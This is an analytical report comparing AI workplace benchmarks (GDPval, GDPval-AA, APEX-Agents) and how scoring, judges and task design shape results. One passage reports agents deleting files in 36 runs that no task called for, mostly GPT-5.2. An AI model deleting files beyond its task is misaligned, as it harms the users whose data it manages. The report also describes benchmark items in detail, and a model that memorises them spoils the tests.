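By July, OpenAI had replaced the win-or-tie rate in its results table with ratings from GDPval-AA, an outside company's version of the test (*GPT‑5.6*, 2026). In September, the tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* included neither measure. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* called GDPval "the missing number". One plausible reason is that the test was no longer worth the money. The original version took about a year of expert time per model, and by April several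 models were within a few points of each other.

### GDPval-AA

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, runs GDPval-AA on the 220 public tasks. Every model works in the same harness, Stirrup, which lets it run commands and browse the web. This removes one weakness of OpenAI's original comparison, in which Claude and GPT-5 worked in different software.

The first version had no human baseline. A judge model, Gemini 3 Pro, compared the work of two AI models at a time, and Artificial Analysis turned the results into Elo ratings. Elo is a rating system from chess in which only the difference between two ratings matters. On the usual scale, a model 100 points ahead should win about 64% of comparisons, and one 400 points ahead about 91%. Such ratings can show that one model's spreadsheets are better than another's, but not whether a client would accept either.

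The second version partly fixed this. It set human performance at 1,000 points, replaced the single judge with a rotating panel of leading models, and raised the limit on an agent's turns from 100 to 250 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In OpenAI's July table, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were practically equal, with 1,760 and 1,748 points.

Two models have both an official score and a rating from this version, and the results don't match well. GPT-5.5 had 1,494 points, which on the usual scale implies a score of about 94% against a professional. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 962, which implies about 45%. OpenAI's win-or-tie rates for the two were 84.9% and 67.3%. Elo counts a tie as half a win and OpenAI's rate counts it in full, but adjusting for this would make the mismatch for GPT-5.5 larger. Human graders may be less consistent than the judge models, which would push both official scores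 towards the middle. The humans and the judge models might also reward different things, and the tested models used different software in the two evaluations. Whatever the cause, a GDPval-AA rating is not a reliable substitute for OpenAI's measure.

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on this test, so it would be expected to win about 44% of comparisons between the two. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. It may have spent less effort checking and polishing its files, although the number of turns alone doesn't prove this. The lower score could help explain why OpenAI left GDPval-AA out of its September tables, but not why it had already stopped publishing its own win-or-tie rate.

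The current version, 2.1, again ties the scale to an AI model, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash set at 1,600 points, so the ratings no longer directly show how far models are from a professional. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' table with 1,866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. The margins of error are about 26 points either way, so any of the three could be the best.

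Artificial Analysis now gives the test less weight, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists GDPval-AA among the additional tests that don't count towards the company's main index. GDPval-AA's tasks are public, and in September Artificial Analysis (2026) shifted the index towards private tests to prevent gaming. Gaming is also a concern for OpenAI's official scores if they still come from the public tasks.

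### What the tasks leave out

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval excludes much of office work. The tasks involve no communication with other people and no proprietary software. They also avoid personal data and work that relies heavily on tacit knowledge, which people pick up on the job and rarely write down. For example, an account manager might know that a client always rejects the first quote, but GDPval doesn't measure that kind of knowledge.

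The requests are also precise, and each prompt explains the whole context, whereas in an office it often takes effort to find out what the task is. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI shortened the prompts. However, the professionals who graded the work rated 89% of the original public prompts as about as clear and detailed as a real request. The prompts could still differ from office work, because a manager's request, even a clear one, usually goes to someone who already knows the company and can ask questions.

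In GDPval, the model receives one request and delivers one set of files. It can't ask questions, show a draft or respond to comments. A professional might send a rough version after an hour and learn that the client wanted something else. This one-shot format favors the model on tasks that the prompt fully specifies, and provides little evidence about tasks where the first version would normally be revised after feedback.

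Web access creates a different problem, because the web changes. Brand and Burnham found that more than half of the tasks involve research and depend on live web pages. By February 2026, two of the public tasks relied on sources that were no longer accessible. About 5% were written as if from a date that has now passed, so a model tested later can look up what happened. One of these asks for a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025.

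Hindsight can't account for much of the rise in scores. If it made 5% of tasks easier, a model would gain at most five points, while OpenAI's best score rose by about 46. Still, the professionals' work on such tasks stays as it was in 2025, so the comparison will become less fair as more tasks go out of date.

Brand and Burnham also question what the graders were judging. A client paying for an insurance report cares whether its conclusions are right, but a clean layout could sway a grader. Brand and Burnham found little information about how OpenAI encouraged graders to think like a paying customer. The long grading times suggest that most graders did more than glance at the formatting. Even so, Claude's strength in appearance helped it take first place in the original results, and a wrong number in a well-designed report can hurt a client more than plain formatting would.

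## Agents in simulated workplaces: APEX-Agents at release

In APEX-Agents, unlike in GDPval, an agent gets the files of an entire project and has to work out which ones are relevant to its task. Mercor had professionals act out the projects and then write the tasks, so that the files would have a realistic history.

### From a survey to 33 projects

Mercor began by asking 227 analysts, consultants and lawyers from its own pool how they spend their time. Vidgen and colleagues report that core job activities take up 47% of that time. The benchmark mostly leaves out the rest, which goes to meetings, messages, administration, learning and unproductive time.

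The survey informed the choice of tasks, but the mix of tasks only loosely matches how professionals spend their time. Lawyers spend 25% of their core time on research, and 47 of the 160 law tasks (29%) are legal research. Bankers spend 14% of their core time on research, but only three of the 160 banking tasks are market or sector research. Another 88 are cash-flow valuations or sensitivity analyses, which test how a result changes with its assumptions. Preparing and giving presentations takes up 12% of bankers' core time and 15% of consultants', but only six tasks in the whole benchmark ask for slides. Mercor seems to have favored tasks whose answers are easy to check.

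For each project, a team of experts took on roles such as partner and associate, and one expert played the customer. They spent five to ten days emailing each other, doing research, and producing spreadsheets, reports and slide decks. In one scenario, consultants from the invented firm NorthPoint Strategy Partners plan a five-year international expansion for a company called PureLife Wellness. Foody and colleagues say that the file-storage company Box helped define what a realistic file system looks like, and that Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, gave feedback on the law projects.

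APEX-Agents has 10 worlds in banking, 11 in consulting and 12 in law, with an average of 166 files each. Most involve only fictional companies, but nine involve real companies in invented situations and two mix real and fictional companies.

Brand and Burnham describe the file systems as intentionally messy, with duplicate files and half-finished work from unrelated projects. One law task asks whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under GDPR, the EU's privacy law. The folders contain details of the breach and articles about GDPR, but also another client's files and privacy laws from outside the EU. An agent may apply the wrong law if it reads too little, but it will waste a lot of effort if it reads everything.

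### Tasks written against the models

Once a world was complete, experts wrote between 8 and 20 tasks for it, all solvable from the files inside. While writing, they could run a task on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro and revise it based on the output. Vidgen and colleagues call this iterating "adversarially". Brand and Burnham say it's unclear how much this made the tasks unrepresentative of ordinary work. The 24% pass rate therefore applies to tasks that experts partly shaped around models' mistakes.

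This method may also have affected the ranking. The three models that the experts wrote against all scored 18.3% or 18.4%. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which weren't among the three, scored about five points higher. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 and would probably have beaten it anyway, but Flash's lead over the larger Gemini 3 Pro is more surprising. Grok 4 wasn't among the three either and scored 15.2%, so the pattern is only suggestive.

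In 422 of the 480 tasks, the agent only has to reply with a short message. In the other 58, it has to produce a file, either by creating a new document, spreadsheet or presentation (39 tasks) or by editing an existing one (19 tasks).

The rubrics are short too, with one to ten criteria and an average of 4.06. Banking tasks average only 2.93, because many of them require a single figure from a long calculation. Across all tasks, 92 have one criterion and 79 have two. Experts also wrote a model answer, called the gold output, for every task and graded it by hand to check that the rubric matched the request.

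### A price-to-earnings ratio

Vidgen and colleagues chose one task as an example because it is brief. The agent must calculate the price-to-earnings ratio of Kenvue (KVUE), the maker of Tylenol, to two decimal places. It must use the implied share price from the team's discounted cash flow model and the diluted earnings per share from a set of annual financials dated December 23, 2025.

The final calculation is a single division. A discounted cash flow model estimates a company's value from the cash it is expected to generate, and the implied share price is what one share would be worth if that estimate were right. Diluted earnings per share is the company's profit divided by the number of shares that would exist if, for example, employees used their stock options.

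The agent needs two figures, probably from two files, and an average banking world has 172 files. It could go wrong by

- opening an old or duplicate copy of the valuation model,
- using the market price of the shares instead of the implied price,
- using basic earnings per share, which ignore the potential extra shares,
- reading financials with a different date, or
- rounding the inputs before dividing.

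Suppose, with invented numbers, that the implied price is $22.40 and diluted earnings are $0.76 per share. The correct ratio is 29.47. Using basic earnings of $0.77 instead would give 29.09, and using a market price of $17.20 instead of the implied price would give 22.63. All three ratios are plausible for a large company, so a reader couldn't tell from the answer alone that an input was wrong.

If the ratio is the only criterion, an agent that finds both files but reads one wrong line scores zero, the same as an agent that never opens a spreadsheet.

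### How the agent works

Mercor's harness uses ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting"), a common version of the agent loop. The agent starts with a to-do list and a few meta-tools, which let it list the other tools, read their descriptions and add them to its "toolbelt". It has to add tools before it can open a spreadsheet or search a PDF. Mercor chose this design because loading the descriptions of all 63 tools would take up space in the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. Two of the banking worlds have another 187 tools for company filings and market data.

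For the Kenvue task, an efficient run might go like this:

1. Add the tools for listing files and reading spreadsheets.
2. List the files and choose the valuation model and the financials.
3. Find the right tabs and read the two figures.
4. Divide one by the other in code.
5. Submit the result with a special final-answer tool, which is the only way to complete a task.

More than a fifth of the agents' tool calls went to managing the toolbelt. The averages that Vidgen and colleagues report imply about 1.27 million calls across all eight agents, of which around 200,000 added a tool to the toolbelt and 78,000 inspected one. The most common call was code execution, with 256,000 uses, and agents listed files 164,000 times. No mail or chat tool was among the ten most used.

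Every agent gets the same standing instructions to work independently, use code for calculations and not round numbers unless the task requires it. Agents can't ask for clarification. Web search is off, which keeps the test reproducible and avoids GDPval's problem with web pages that change or disappear.

When the conversation reaches 70% of the context window limit, the harness summarizes it and keeps only the last ten messages unchanged. An agent that read the client's preferred tax rate 40 steps earlier will then know it only if the summary includes it. Mercor chose the 250-step limit because agents that went further were usually stuck in a loop.

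### How reliable the grading is

The judge model is Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning set to low. Before it grades a criterion, a helper model identifies which piece of work the criterion refers to, such as an edited spreadsheet, and a conversion service extracts the text from any files. The January results required about 125,000 of these grades.

To test the judge, Mercor took 60 tasks and collected outputs from three models for each. Experts graded the outputs without seeing the judge's decisions, producing 747 labels. The judge agreed with 736 of these labels (98.5%). It wrongly rejected 4 of the 212 criteria that the experts considered met, and wrongly accepted 7 of the 535 that they considered unmet.

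Small error rates add up when a pass requires meeting every criterion. If the judge wrongly rejected 1.9% of met criteria at random, a perfect answer to a task with four criteria would fail about 7% of the time (1 − 0.981⁴). The real figure is probably lower, because Vidgen and colleagues also ran the judge on all 480 gold outputs and it graded every criterion correctly. But agents' answers are likely to be messier than gold outputs, and four errors are too few for a precise estimate.

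The judge doesn't receive the agent's steps, so persuasive reasoning in them can't influence the grade, but a correct number reached by the wrong method passes.

Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the eight models tested, and it came first. In the judge test, it made one false acceptance among 84 criteria for its own outputs. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because a sample this small is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. The criteria are narrow, such as whether a ratio is 29.47, which leaves little room for favoritism. Still, Flash finished only one point ahead of GPT-5.2, so even a slight bias could have decided first place, though it could hardly explain Flash's lead of more than five points over the other six models.

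### Professionals try 96 of the tasks

Mercor also asked experts to do 96 of the tasks, a fifth of the benchmark, from scratch. None of the experts had written or reviewed the tasks they were given. This baselining study was meant to check that the tasks were possible, the rubrics fair and the time estimates realistic.

In the study, 10% of tasks had a minor problem with their prompt, rubric or metadata. Mercor fixed these problems and applied the corrections to the rest of the dataset. However, experts didn't independently work through the other 384 tasks, so those tasks may still have contained other kinds of faults.

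The experts needed 1.37 hours per task on average. The original estimates for the same 96 tasks averaged 1.70 hours, which is 0.33 hours, or about 24%, too high. Vidgen and colleagues give the error as 0.45 hours, or 33%, because they compare the experts' time on the sample with the average estimate for the entire benchmark (1.82 hours). If the other estimates are also about 24% too high, the average task in the benchmark takes a professional about an hour and a half.

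Vidgen and colleagues don't report how many of the 96 tasks the experts passed, so the benchmark lacks a human baseline. A competent professional could also open the wrong version of a spreadsheet or disagree with whoever wrote the rubric, and so might score further below 100% than readers may assume.

### The January results

Each of the eight agents attempted every task eight times, for a total of 30,720 runs. The last three columns show Pass@1 for each job:

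| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass^8 | Mean score | Banking | Consulting | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 36.7% | 13.4% | 39.5% | 26.7% | 19.3% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 40.0% | 11.0% | 38.7% | 27.3% | 22.7% | 18.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | 34.0% | 8.8% | 34.8% | 21.6% | 13.2% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% | 37.3% | 6.5% | 34.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 23.9% |
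| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 31.0% | 7.7% | 32.9% | 27.3% | 12.3% | 15.3% |
| Grok 4 | 15.2% | 32.9% | 4.7% | 30.3% | 17.0% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.7% | 11.5% | 1.2% | 14.5% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 7.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.0% | 14.4% | 0.3% | 11.5% | 1.2% | 2.9% | 8.0% |

The difference between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 isn't statistically significant, but both did significantly better than all the others. The next four can't be reliably ranked against each other. GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2 Thinking, the only open-weight models tested, scored far lower.

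No model was best in every job. GPT-5 tied for first place in banking but passed less than half as many tasks in consulting. GPT-5.2 led in consulting but was seven points behind Flash in law. Each job has only 160 tasks, so the scores have a margin of error of up to about six points either way, and small differences within a column could be due to chance.

In eight attempts at each task, GPT-5.2 passed 40% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time. It passed the other 29% on some attempts and failed them on others.

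More attempts helped much less than one might expect from the Pass@1 scores. If Flash had an independent 24% chance of passing each task on every attempt, it would pass 89% of the tasks at least once in eight tries (1 − 0.76⁸). It passed only 36.7%, because it was likely to pass some tasks and unlikely to pass most. For each of the eight agents, the eighth attempt added no more than one percentage point to the share of tasks passed at least once.

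Vidgen and colleagues conclude that the agents differ little in consistency, because their ranking hardly changes as the number of required successes rises. The two Gemini models look like an exception. Gemini 3 Pro solved slightly more tasks than Flash at least once in eight runs (Pass@8), but fewer than half as many in all eight (Pass^8).

Flash also took more steps and used far more tokens, averaging 54 steps and 5.3 million tokens per run, compared with 35 steps and 1.0 million tokens for GPT-5.2, and 19 steps and 467,000 tokens for Opus 4.5. Nearly all of these tokens are input. The input includes the conversation so far, which is counted again each time the harness sends it to the model. Taking more steps isn't enough to do well, however, as Kimi K2 Thinking took 92 per run and came last.

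### How the agents failed

Mercor sorted the runs that didn't pass into three groups. Some met no criteria, some met part of the rubric, and some ran out of steps:

| Model | No criteria met | Some criteria met | Out of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.3% | 32.6% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.8% | 33.5% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.4% | 35.1% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.6% | 34.9% | 0.1% |
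| GPT-5 | 46.9% | 33.7% | 1.1% |
| Grok 4 | 50.5% | 34.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.2% | 26.6% | 6.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 47.1% | 19.1% | 29.8% |

Every agent scored zero in at least 40% of its runs. The short rubrics are part of the reason, because a task with one criterion allows no partial credit. But only 19% of tasks have a single criterion. Even if Flash had scored zero on all of them, more than half of its zeros would have come from tasks with at least two criteria.

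Most of the partly successful runs also fell well short of meeting every criterion. If runs that hit the step limit earned nothing, the mean scores imply that Flash and GPT-5.2 met slightly less than half of the criteria in these runs, or about two out of four in a typical one. Some of that work might still have been useful, but it would have needed more than a quick correction.

Agents did worse when they had to produce a file, with pass rates lower by 4.9 points for Flash, 7.2 for GPT-5.2 and 5.0 for Opus 4.5. With only 58 such tasks, differences of this size could easily be chance. Faulty software could also explain them. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes a PowerPoint tool that returned an empty result even when it had worked, and a method of comparing files that made tasks hard to grade properly. Mercor found these faults while training models in a related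 setup and hasn't shown that they affected the January runs.

Agents deleted files in 36 runs, or about one in 850, although no task called for deletion. GPT-5.2 accounted for 21 of these runs, while Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking had none. The rubrics cover what the output must contain, so an agent could delete an unrelated file and still pass. An employer would probably care more about such deletions than about a few points of Pass@1.

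Vidgen and colleagues also found that successful runs tended to be shorter. In 937 cases where the same agent had both passed and failed the same task, the passing runs took about six fewer steps on average. The researchers suggest that the agents avoided repeating unproductive actions in those runs.

Hard tasks can make runs both longer and more likely to fail, so it is important to compare runs of the same task. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites research by Mehtiyev and Assunção on 9,374 runs of coding agents, in which longer runs were associated with failure before the researchers controlled for difficulty and with success afterward. Mercor compared runs of the same task and still found that shorter runs did better, so coding and office work may differ.

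A few very long runs could also explain the gap. If 3% of the failing runs went on for 250 steps instead of ending at around 40, that alone would raise the average for all failing runs by about six steps. The result therefore doesn't show that an agent would do better if it stopped sooner.

### Mercor's explanation

When Mercor released the benchmark, Foody and colleagues argued that many of the failing agents were capable enough to do the work. They blamed the failures on trouble with ambiguity, with locating the correct file and with remembering context over a whole job. This explanation is plausible, but the January analysis records how runs ended and doesn't identify what caused the failures.

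The repeated attempts support part of the claim. GPT-5.2's Pass@8 is 17 points higher than its Pass@1, so it was capable of a correct answer on many of the tasks it failed. The attempts provide no such evidence for the 60% of tasks it never passed. Separating these problems from capability is also odd, since finding the right file is one of the abilities the benchmark is supposed to test.

There is little direct evidence about keeping track of context. Only 3.2% of Flash's runs ran out of steps, and the rate was even lower for the other closed models, so endless loops explain few of their failures. Flash also handled the most text and still came first. Dividing its average input by its average number of steps gives roughly 98,000 tokens per step, compared with 29,000 for GPT-5.2. A better test would compare runs before and after the harness had to summarize the conversation, but Vidgen and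 colleagues don't report one.

The evidence on finding files is mixed. Listing files made up 16.7% of tool calls in passing runs and 12.3% in other runs, which fits the idea that successful agents look for files more carefully. But this comparison doesn't control for task difficulty, and easy tasks may require fewer calls of other kinds, which would also raise the share spent listing files.

Later benchmarks that classify the causes of failure also find different main causes. In *OfficePrism* (2026), a test of routine business operations, the best agent failed 101 of 420 tasks. Wrong, extra or missing items accounted for nearly three-quarters of the problems with its answers, while formatting accounted for 4%. The agent typically chose the wrong one of two similarly named records or used a slightly wrong search filter. These errors are much like picking the wrong copy of a valuation model.

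*Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026), which tests agents in large collections of files, attributes most failed criteria to missing content and reasoning errors. Missing content could mean that an agent never found a file, or that it read the file and overlooked a detail.

Mercor's later work attributes more of the agents' failures to reasoning errors. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) studied low-scoring runs by the three best models on a set of bookkeeping tasks, also in simulated companies. Reasoning errors made up between 59% and 79% of each model's failures, while failures to gather information or follow instructions made up only about a quarter combined. These models were about half a year newer than those in the January test and may have been better at finding files, so the result doesn't refute Mercor's explanation of the earlier failures. But it makes it risky to assume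 that the earlier agents knew how to do the work and failed only because they couldn't find the right files.

In September, Bennett and colleagues acknowledged that some of the original tasks could have been more specific. An agent that couldn't ask for clarification might have chosen a reasonable interpretation and failed because the rubric assumed another.

The tools probably caused some failures as well. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, two newer models attempted all 480 tasks, and their mean scores were 4.8 and 7.4 points higher with a plain command line than with Mercor's application tools.

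## Why the same models scored so much lower on APEX-Agents

GPT-5 scored the 67% on APEX-v1 and Gemini 3 Flash the 24% on APEX-Agents, so the two headline figures differ partly because they come from different models. Four leading models took both tests, however, and Mercor published the results within about two months of each other. On both tests it ran each model eight times per task, with reasoning set to high where the model allowed it. The APEX-v1 scores here come from the extended version:

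| Model | APEX-v1 mean score | APEX-Agents mean score | APEX-Agents Pass@1 | Total fall (points) | Part due to Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.0% | 32.9% | 18.3% | 48.7 | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.3% | 34.1% | 18.4% | 45.9 | 34% |
| Grok 4 | 63.5% | 30.3% | 15.2% | 48.3 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63.1% | 34.8% | 18.4% | 44.7 | 37% |

GPT-5's mean score was 34.1 points lower on APEX-Agents than on the earlier test, and its Pass@1 score, which counts only complete passes, was another 14.6 points lower. Across the four models, the switch to Pass@1 accounts for about a third of the fall. The other two-thirds, an average of 31 points, remain when both tests use the mean score.

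APEX-v1 also covers medicine, which APEX-Agents leaves out, but this explains little of the gap in scores. Each job in APEX-v1 has 100 cases, so the score without medicine is the average of the other three jobs, which is 67.4% for GPT-5, 65.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, 63.2% for Grok 4 and 62.5% for Opus 4.5. None of these differs from the model's original score by more than a point.

### How rubric length affects complete passes

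All-or-nothing scoring is harsher on long rubrics, because each extra criterion is another chance to fail. Suppose a model has the same chance p of meeting every criterion, and that meeting one has no effect on the others. Its chance of meeting all n criteria is then pⁿ. With GPT-5's score on APEX-v1 and Gemini 3 Flash's on APEX-Agents, this gives

- 0.67^14.81 = 0.3% complete passes on APEX-v1
- 0.395^4.06 = 2% complete passes on APEX-Agents

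Flash actually passed 24% of the tasks, about ten times as many, so its successes must cluster within tasks.

A banking task described in Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents* shows how this happens. The agent has to edit a merger model, changing the expected cost savings and the fall in the buyer's share price, and then produce two small tables of results. The rubric has eight criteria, one for each cell. All eight numbers come from the same spreadsheet, so an agent that makes both changes correctly will probably meet every criterion, but misreading one assumption may make all the numbers wrong.

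The calculation is also only illustrative because it treats every task as if it had the average number of criteria, when 92 of the 480 tasks have one criterion and 79 have two. At a 39.5% pass rate per criterion, those 171 tasks would bring the overall pass rate to about 10%. The remaining tasks average 5.5 criteria and would add between half a percentage point and three points, depending on how much the number of criteria varies among them. So even without any clustering, the formula gives 10% to 13% once it accounts for short rubrics. That is still about half of Flash's score, and it assumes that tasks with short rubrics are no harder than the rest. In banking they may well be harder, because a single figure can depend on a long calculation.

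There is little data on complete passes in APEX-v1. In version 1.0, where the average rubric had 29 criteria, GPT-5 got full marks on two of the 200 cases, or 1%, compared with 18.3% on APEX-Agents. By this measure, GPT-5 did much better as an agent than when it wrote a single reply. It probably got full marks more often on the extended version, which has half as many criteria per case, but Mercor hasn't published the figure.

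The one-third estimate therefore depends on the order of the calculation. It comes from comparing the two tests by mean score and then switching to Pass@1 on APEX-Agents. If the switch to complete passes were made on APEX-v1 first, GPT-5's score would fall from 67% to nearly zero, then rise with the move to APEX-Agents. Neither order is wrong, but the usual comparison of 67% with 24% doesn't show that scores on APEX-v1 would also have been very low under the stricter rule.

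Even the mean scores aren't fully comparable, because the rubrics reward different things. *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (Fennelly, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) includes part of the rubric for the case about the dead musician's recordings. That rubric gives credit for keeping the memo under 1,500 words and for correctly stating general rules of copyright law, as well as for applying them to the musician's contract. Vidgen and colleagues limited the APEX-Agents criteria to elements a task needs to be complete.

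Suppose a valuation requires five intermediate figures and a final share price, and a model gets only the share price wrong. It would score 83% on a rubric that covers all six numbers and zero on one that covers only the share price. Some of the 31-point fall in mean scores may come from this loss of partial credit rather than weaker work. A client who needed the share price might still prefer the stricter rubric. Fennelly and colleagues themselves warn that a reply scoring 60% "might be effectively useless".

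### Law and banking change places

GPT-5 scored 77.9% in law and 61.3% in banking on APEX-v1, but on APEX-Agents it passed 15.3% of the law tasks and 27.3% of the banking tasks. This reversal suggests that a general increase in difficulty from agentic work doesn't fully explain the lower scores.

The other three models show a weaker version of this pattern or none at all:

| Model | Law's lead over banking, APEX-v1 mean score | Law's lead over banking, APEX-Agents Pass@1 |
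|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +16.6 points | −12.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +18.8 points | −1.4 points |
| Grok 4 | +10.6 points | −0.5 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +5.5 points | +5.1 points |

Each job has 160 tasks, so only GPT-5's 12-point deficit in law is clearly larger than chance would explain. Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 did about equally well in the two jobs on APEX-Agents, and Gemini 3 Pro kept nearly the same lead in law.

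Law's longer rubrics are probably part of the explanation. They average 4.57 criteria, compared with 2.93 in banking, so a model has more ways to fail a law task. Consulting, which has the longest rubrics at 4.68 criteria, also fell behind banking. All four models scored slightly higher in consulting than in banking on APEX-v1, but on APEX-Agents their consulting scores were 5 to 15 points below their banking scores.

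Newer models provide a more direct test, because Mercor has published both mean scores and Pass@1 for them by job. The law figures come from Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents*:

| Model | Job | Mean score | Pass@1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Law | 85.7% | 71.2% | 14.5 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Banking | 73.7% | 69.3% | 4.4 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | Law | 85.3% | 70.0% | 15.3 points |
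| Claude Opus 5 | Banking | 70.8% | 66.6% | 4.2 points |

Opus 5.5 scores 12 points higher in law than in banking by mean score, but only two points higher by Pass@1, which grades each task as all-or-nothing. The model, tasks and tools are the same in both cases, so the smaller gap comes from the scoring method.

The same effect might explain GPT-5's reversal. Mercor hasn't published GPT-5's mean scores by job, but the overall scores limit what they could be. Across the three jobs, its mean scores exceed its pass rates by a total of about 44 points. If 5 of those points came from banking, as with the newer models, and the rest were split equally between law and consulting, GPT-5's mean scores would be about 32% in banking and 35% in law, putting law slightly ahead again. This is a guess based on much stronger models, but it shows that the reversal could come entirely from the scoring.

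Tools could help explain why law's lead shrank from 17 points to about two, which scoring would still not explain. On APEX-v1, a model has to do long banking calculations in text, while on APEX-Agents it can run code. Running code does little to help with a legal memo. In law, agents also have to work out which documents and which jurisdiction's laws apply, as in the data-breach task whose folders contain privacy laws from outside the EU.

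These explanations do not easily explain Gemini 3 Pro's banking results. It had the best banking score of the four models on APEX-v1, but on APEX-Agents it passed fewer banking tasks than GPT-5 or Opus 4.5, even though it had the same tools and rubrics. Some of the pattern must therefore come from differences between the models. For instance, one might be better at legal reasoning from a prompt, and another at using spreadsheet tools.

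Experts may also have shaped the pattern when they made tasks harder for particular models. If the lawyers mostly tested their drafts on GPT-5 and the bankers mostly on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 would do worse on legal tasks and Gemini 3 Pro on banking tasks, which is consistent with the results. Vidgen and colleagues don't report which models the experts chose, so this is speculation.

Law's advantage on the single-turn test has since disappeared for at least one model. Mercor's APEX-1 leaderboard now lists Gemini 4 Argon at 83.6% in banking and 78.5% in law. On the revised APEX-Agents, Mercor lists it at 81.9% and 76.7%, so it does about five points better in banking on both tests. Apparently, a strong model can have the same relative strengths across fields when it works as an agent as it does on single-turn tasks.

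### What else changed between the tests

Mean scores fell by 31 points on APEX-Agents. The four models kept only about half of their APEX-v1 mean scores, ranging from 48% for Grok 4 to 55% for Opus 4.5. If agentic work (the need to search, use tools and keep track of many steps) had been the only change, it would have made the models miss about half of the criteria they could otherwise meet.

A loss that large is possible because APEX-v1 includes the few relevant documents in the prompt, while an agent on APEX-Agents has to find them in a large project folder and open them with unfamiliar tools.

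Small error rates also add up over a long run. GPT-5 took 34 steps on average. If each step had a 2% chance of an error that the agent never noticed, about half of such runs would go wrong (1 − 0.98³⁴). Real agents notice and correct some of their mistakes, so they could make errors on more than 2% of steps and still fail about half the time.

But Mercor changed several other things at the same time.

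Experts revised APEX-Agents tasks after seeing how models handled them, which could have made the tasks harder. Fennelly and colleagues describe no such step for version 1.0, although reviewers did check that the prompts were challenging enough. The experts didn't test tasks on Grok 4, yet its mean score fell by 33 points, more than those of Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. So there is no sign that the revisions lowered scores only for the models the experts used. They could have lowered every model's score, though, because models tend to struggle with the same cases. The average correlation between closed models' scores on version 1.0 was 0.73, so a task that an expert rewrote until GPT-5 failed would often be harder for Grok 4 as well.

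The two tests used different judge models, and the choice of judge can affect scores considerably. When Fennelly and colleagues had three models grade the same replies, the strictest and most lenient judges differed by about eight or nine points. The APEX-Agents judge seems close to neutral. In Mercor's check, it accepted 215 criteria where experts accepted 212, which would raise the mean score by less than half a point. If the judges contributed to the fall in scores, it is more likely because the APEX-v1 judge was too lenient.

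**Vague tasks.** An APEX-v1 prompt usually sets out its assumptions at length. The average prompt in version 1.0 was 430 tokens, or roughly 320 words. When an APEX-Agents prompt left something open, the agent had to find the answer in the files, and in the January version it wasn't always there. Bennett and colleagues report that better task specifications raised scores overall in the September revision. But they also changed the judge, the instructions and the selection of tasks, and they don't report the effect of the better specifications separately.

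The two benchmarks have no tasks in common. A new set of banking, consulting and law tasks would have produced different scores even if Mercor had kept the format the same.

On this breakdown, agentic work accounts for up to two-thirds of the fall in scores, and probably less, because that portion also includes the effects of hardening, vague prompts, stricter rubrics and perhaps the judge. The share could still exceed two-thirds, because the APEX-Agents tasks take professionals less time. If that makes them easier, searching and using tools may have lowered the models' scores by more than the fall suggests.

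Mercor could have made a cleaner comparison with the "data rooms" that Fennelly and colleagues had proposed, which were shared collections of files that would serve several prompts. It could have put the documents from existing APEX-v1 cases into such rooms, added irrelevant files, and kept the prompts, rubrics and judge the same. Any fall in a model's score would then have measured the effect of having to find and open the right documents. The reverse test, placing the relevant files from an APEX-Agents task directly in the prompt, would also work.

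The size of the gap also depended on the models available at the time. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 81.1% on the single-turn test and 82.4% on APEX-Agents, and Gemini 4 Carbon at 80.0% and 84.2%. Mercor had revised APEX-Agents by then, so these results don't show how the newer models would have done on the January tasks. But they are evidence against the claim that agentic work always lowers a model's score by 30 points.

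### Shorter tasks and shorter answers

Mercor's launch post encourages a simple story in which models could handle short assignments but failed when the work became long. Foody and colleagues describe the older APEX as a "tool-free" test and say of real workplaces that "tasks take hours, not seconds". That is true of all three benchmarks, and APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks:

| | APEX-v1-extended | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
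|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a professional | 2.7 hours | About 7 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Instructions | One prompt | One prompt | One prompt |
| Source material | All in the prompt | Attached files and the web | A project with about 166 files |
| Tools | None | Yes | Yes |
| Usual output | Text reply | Files | Short message |

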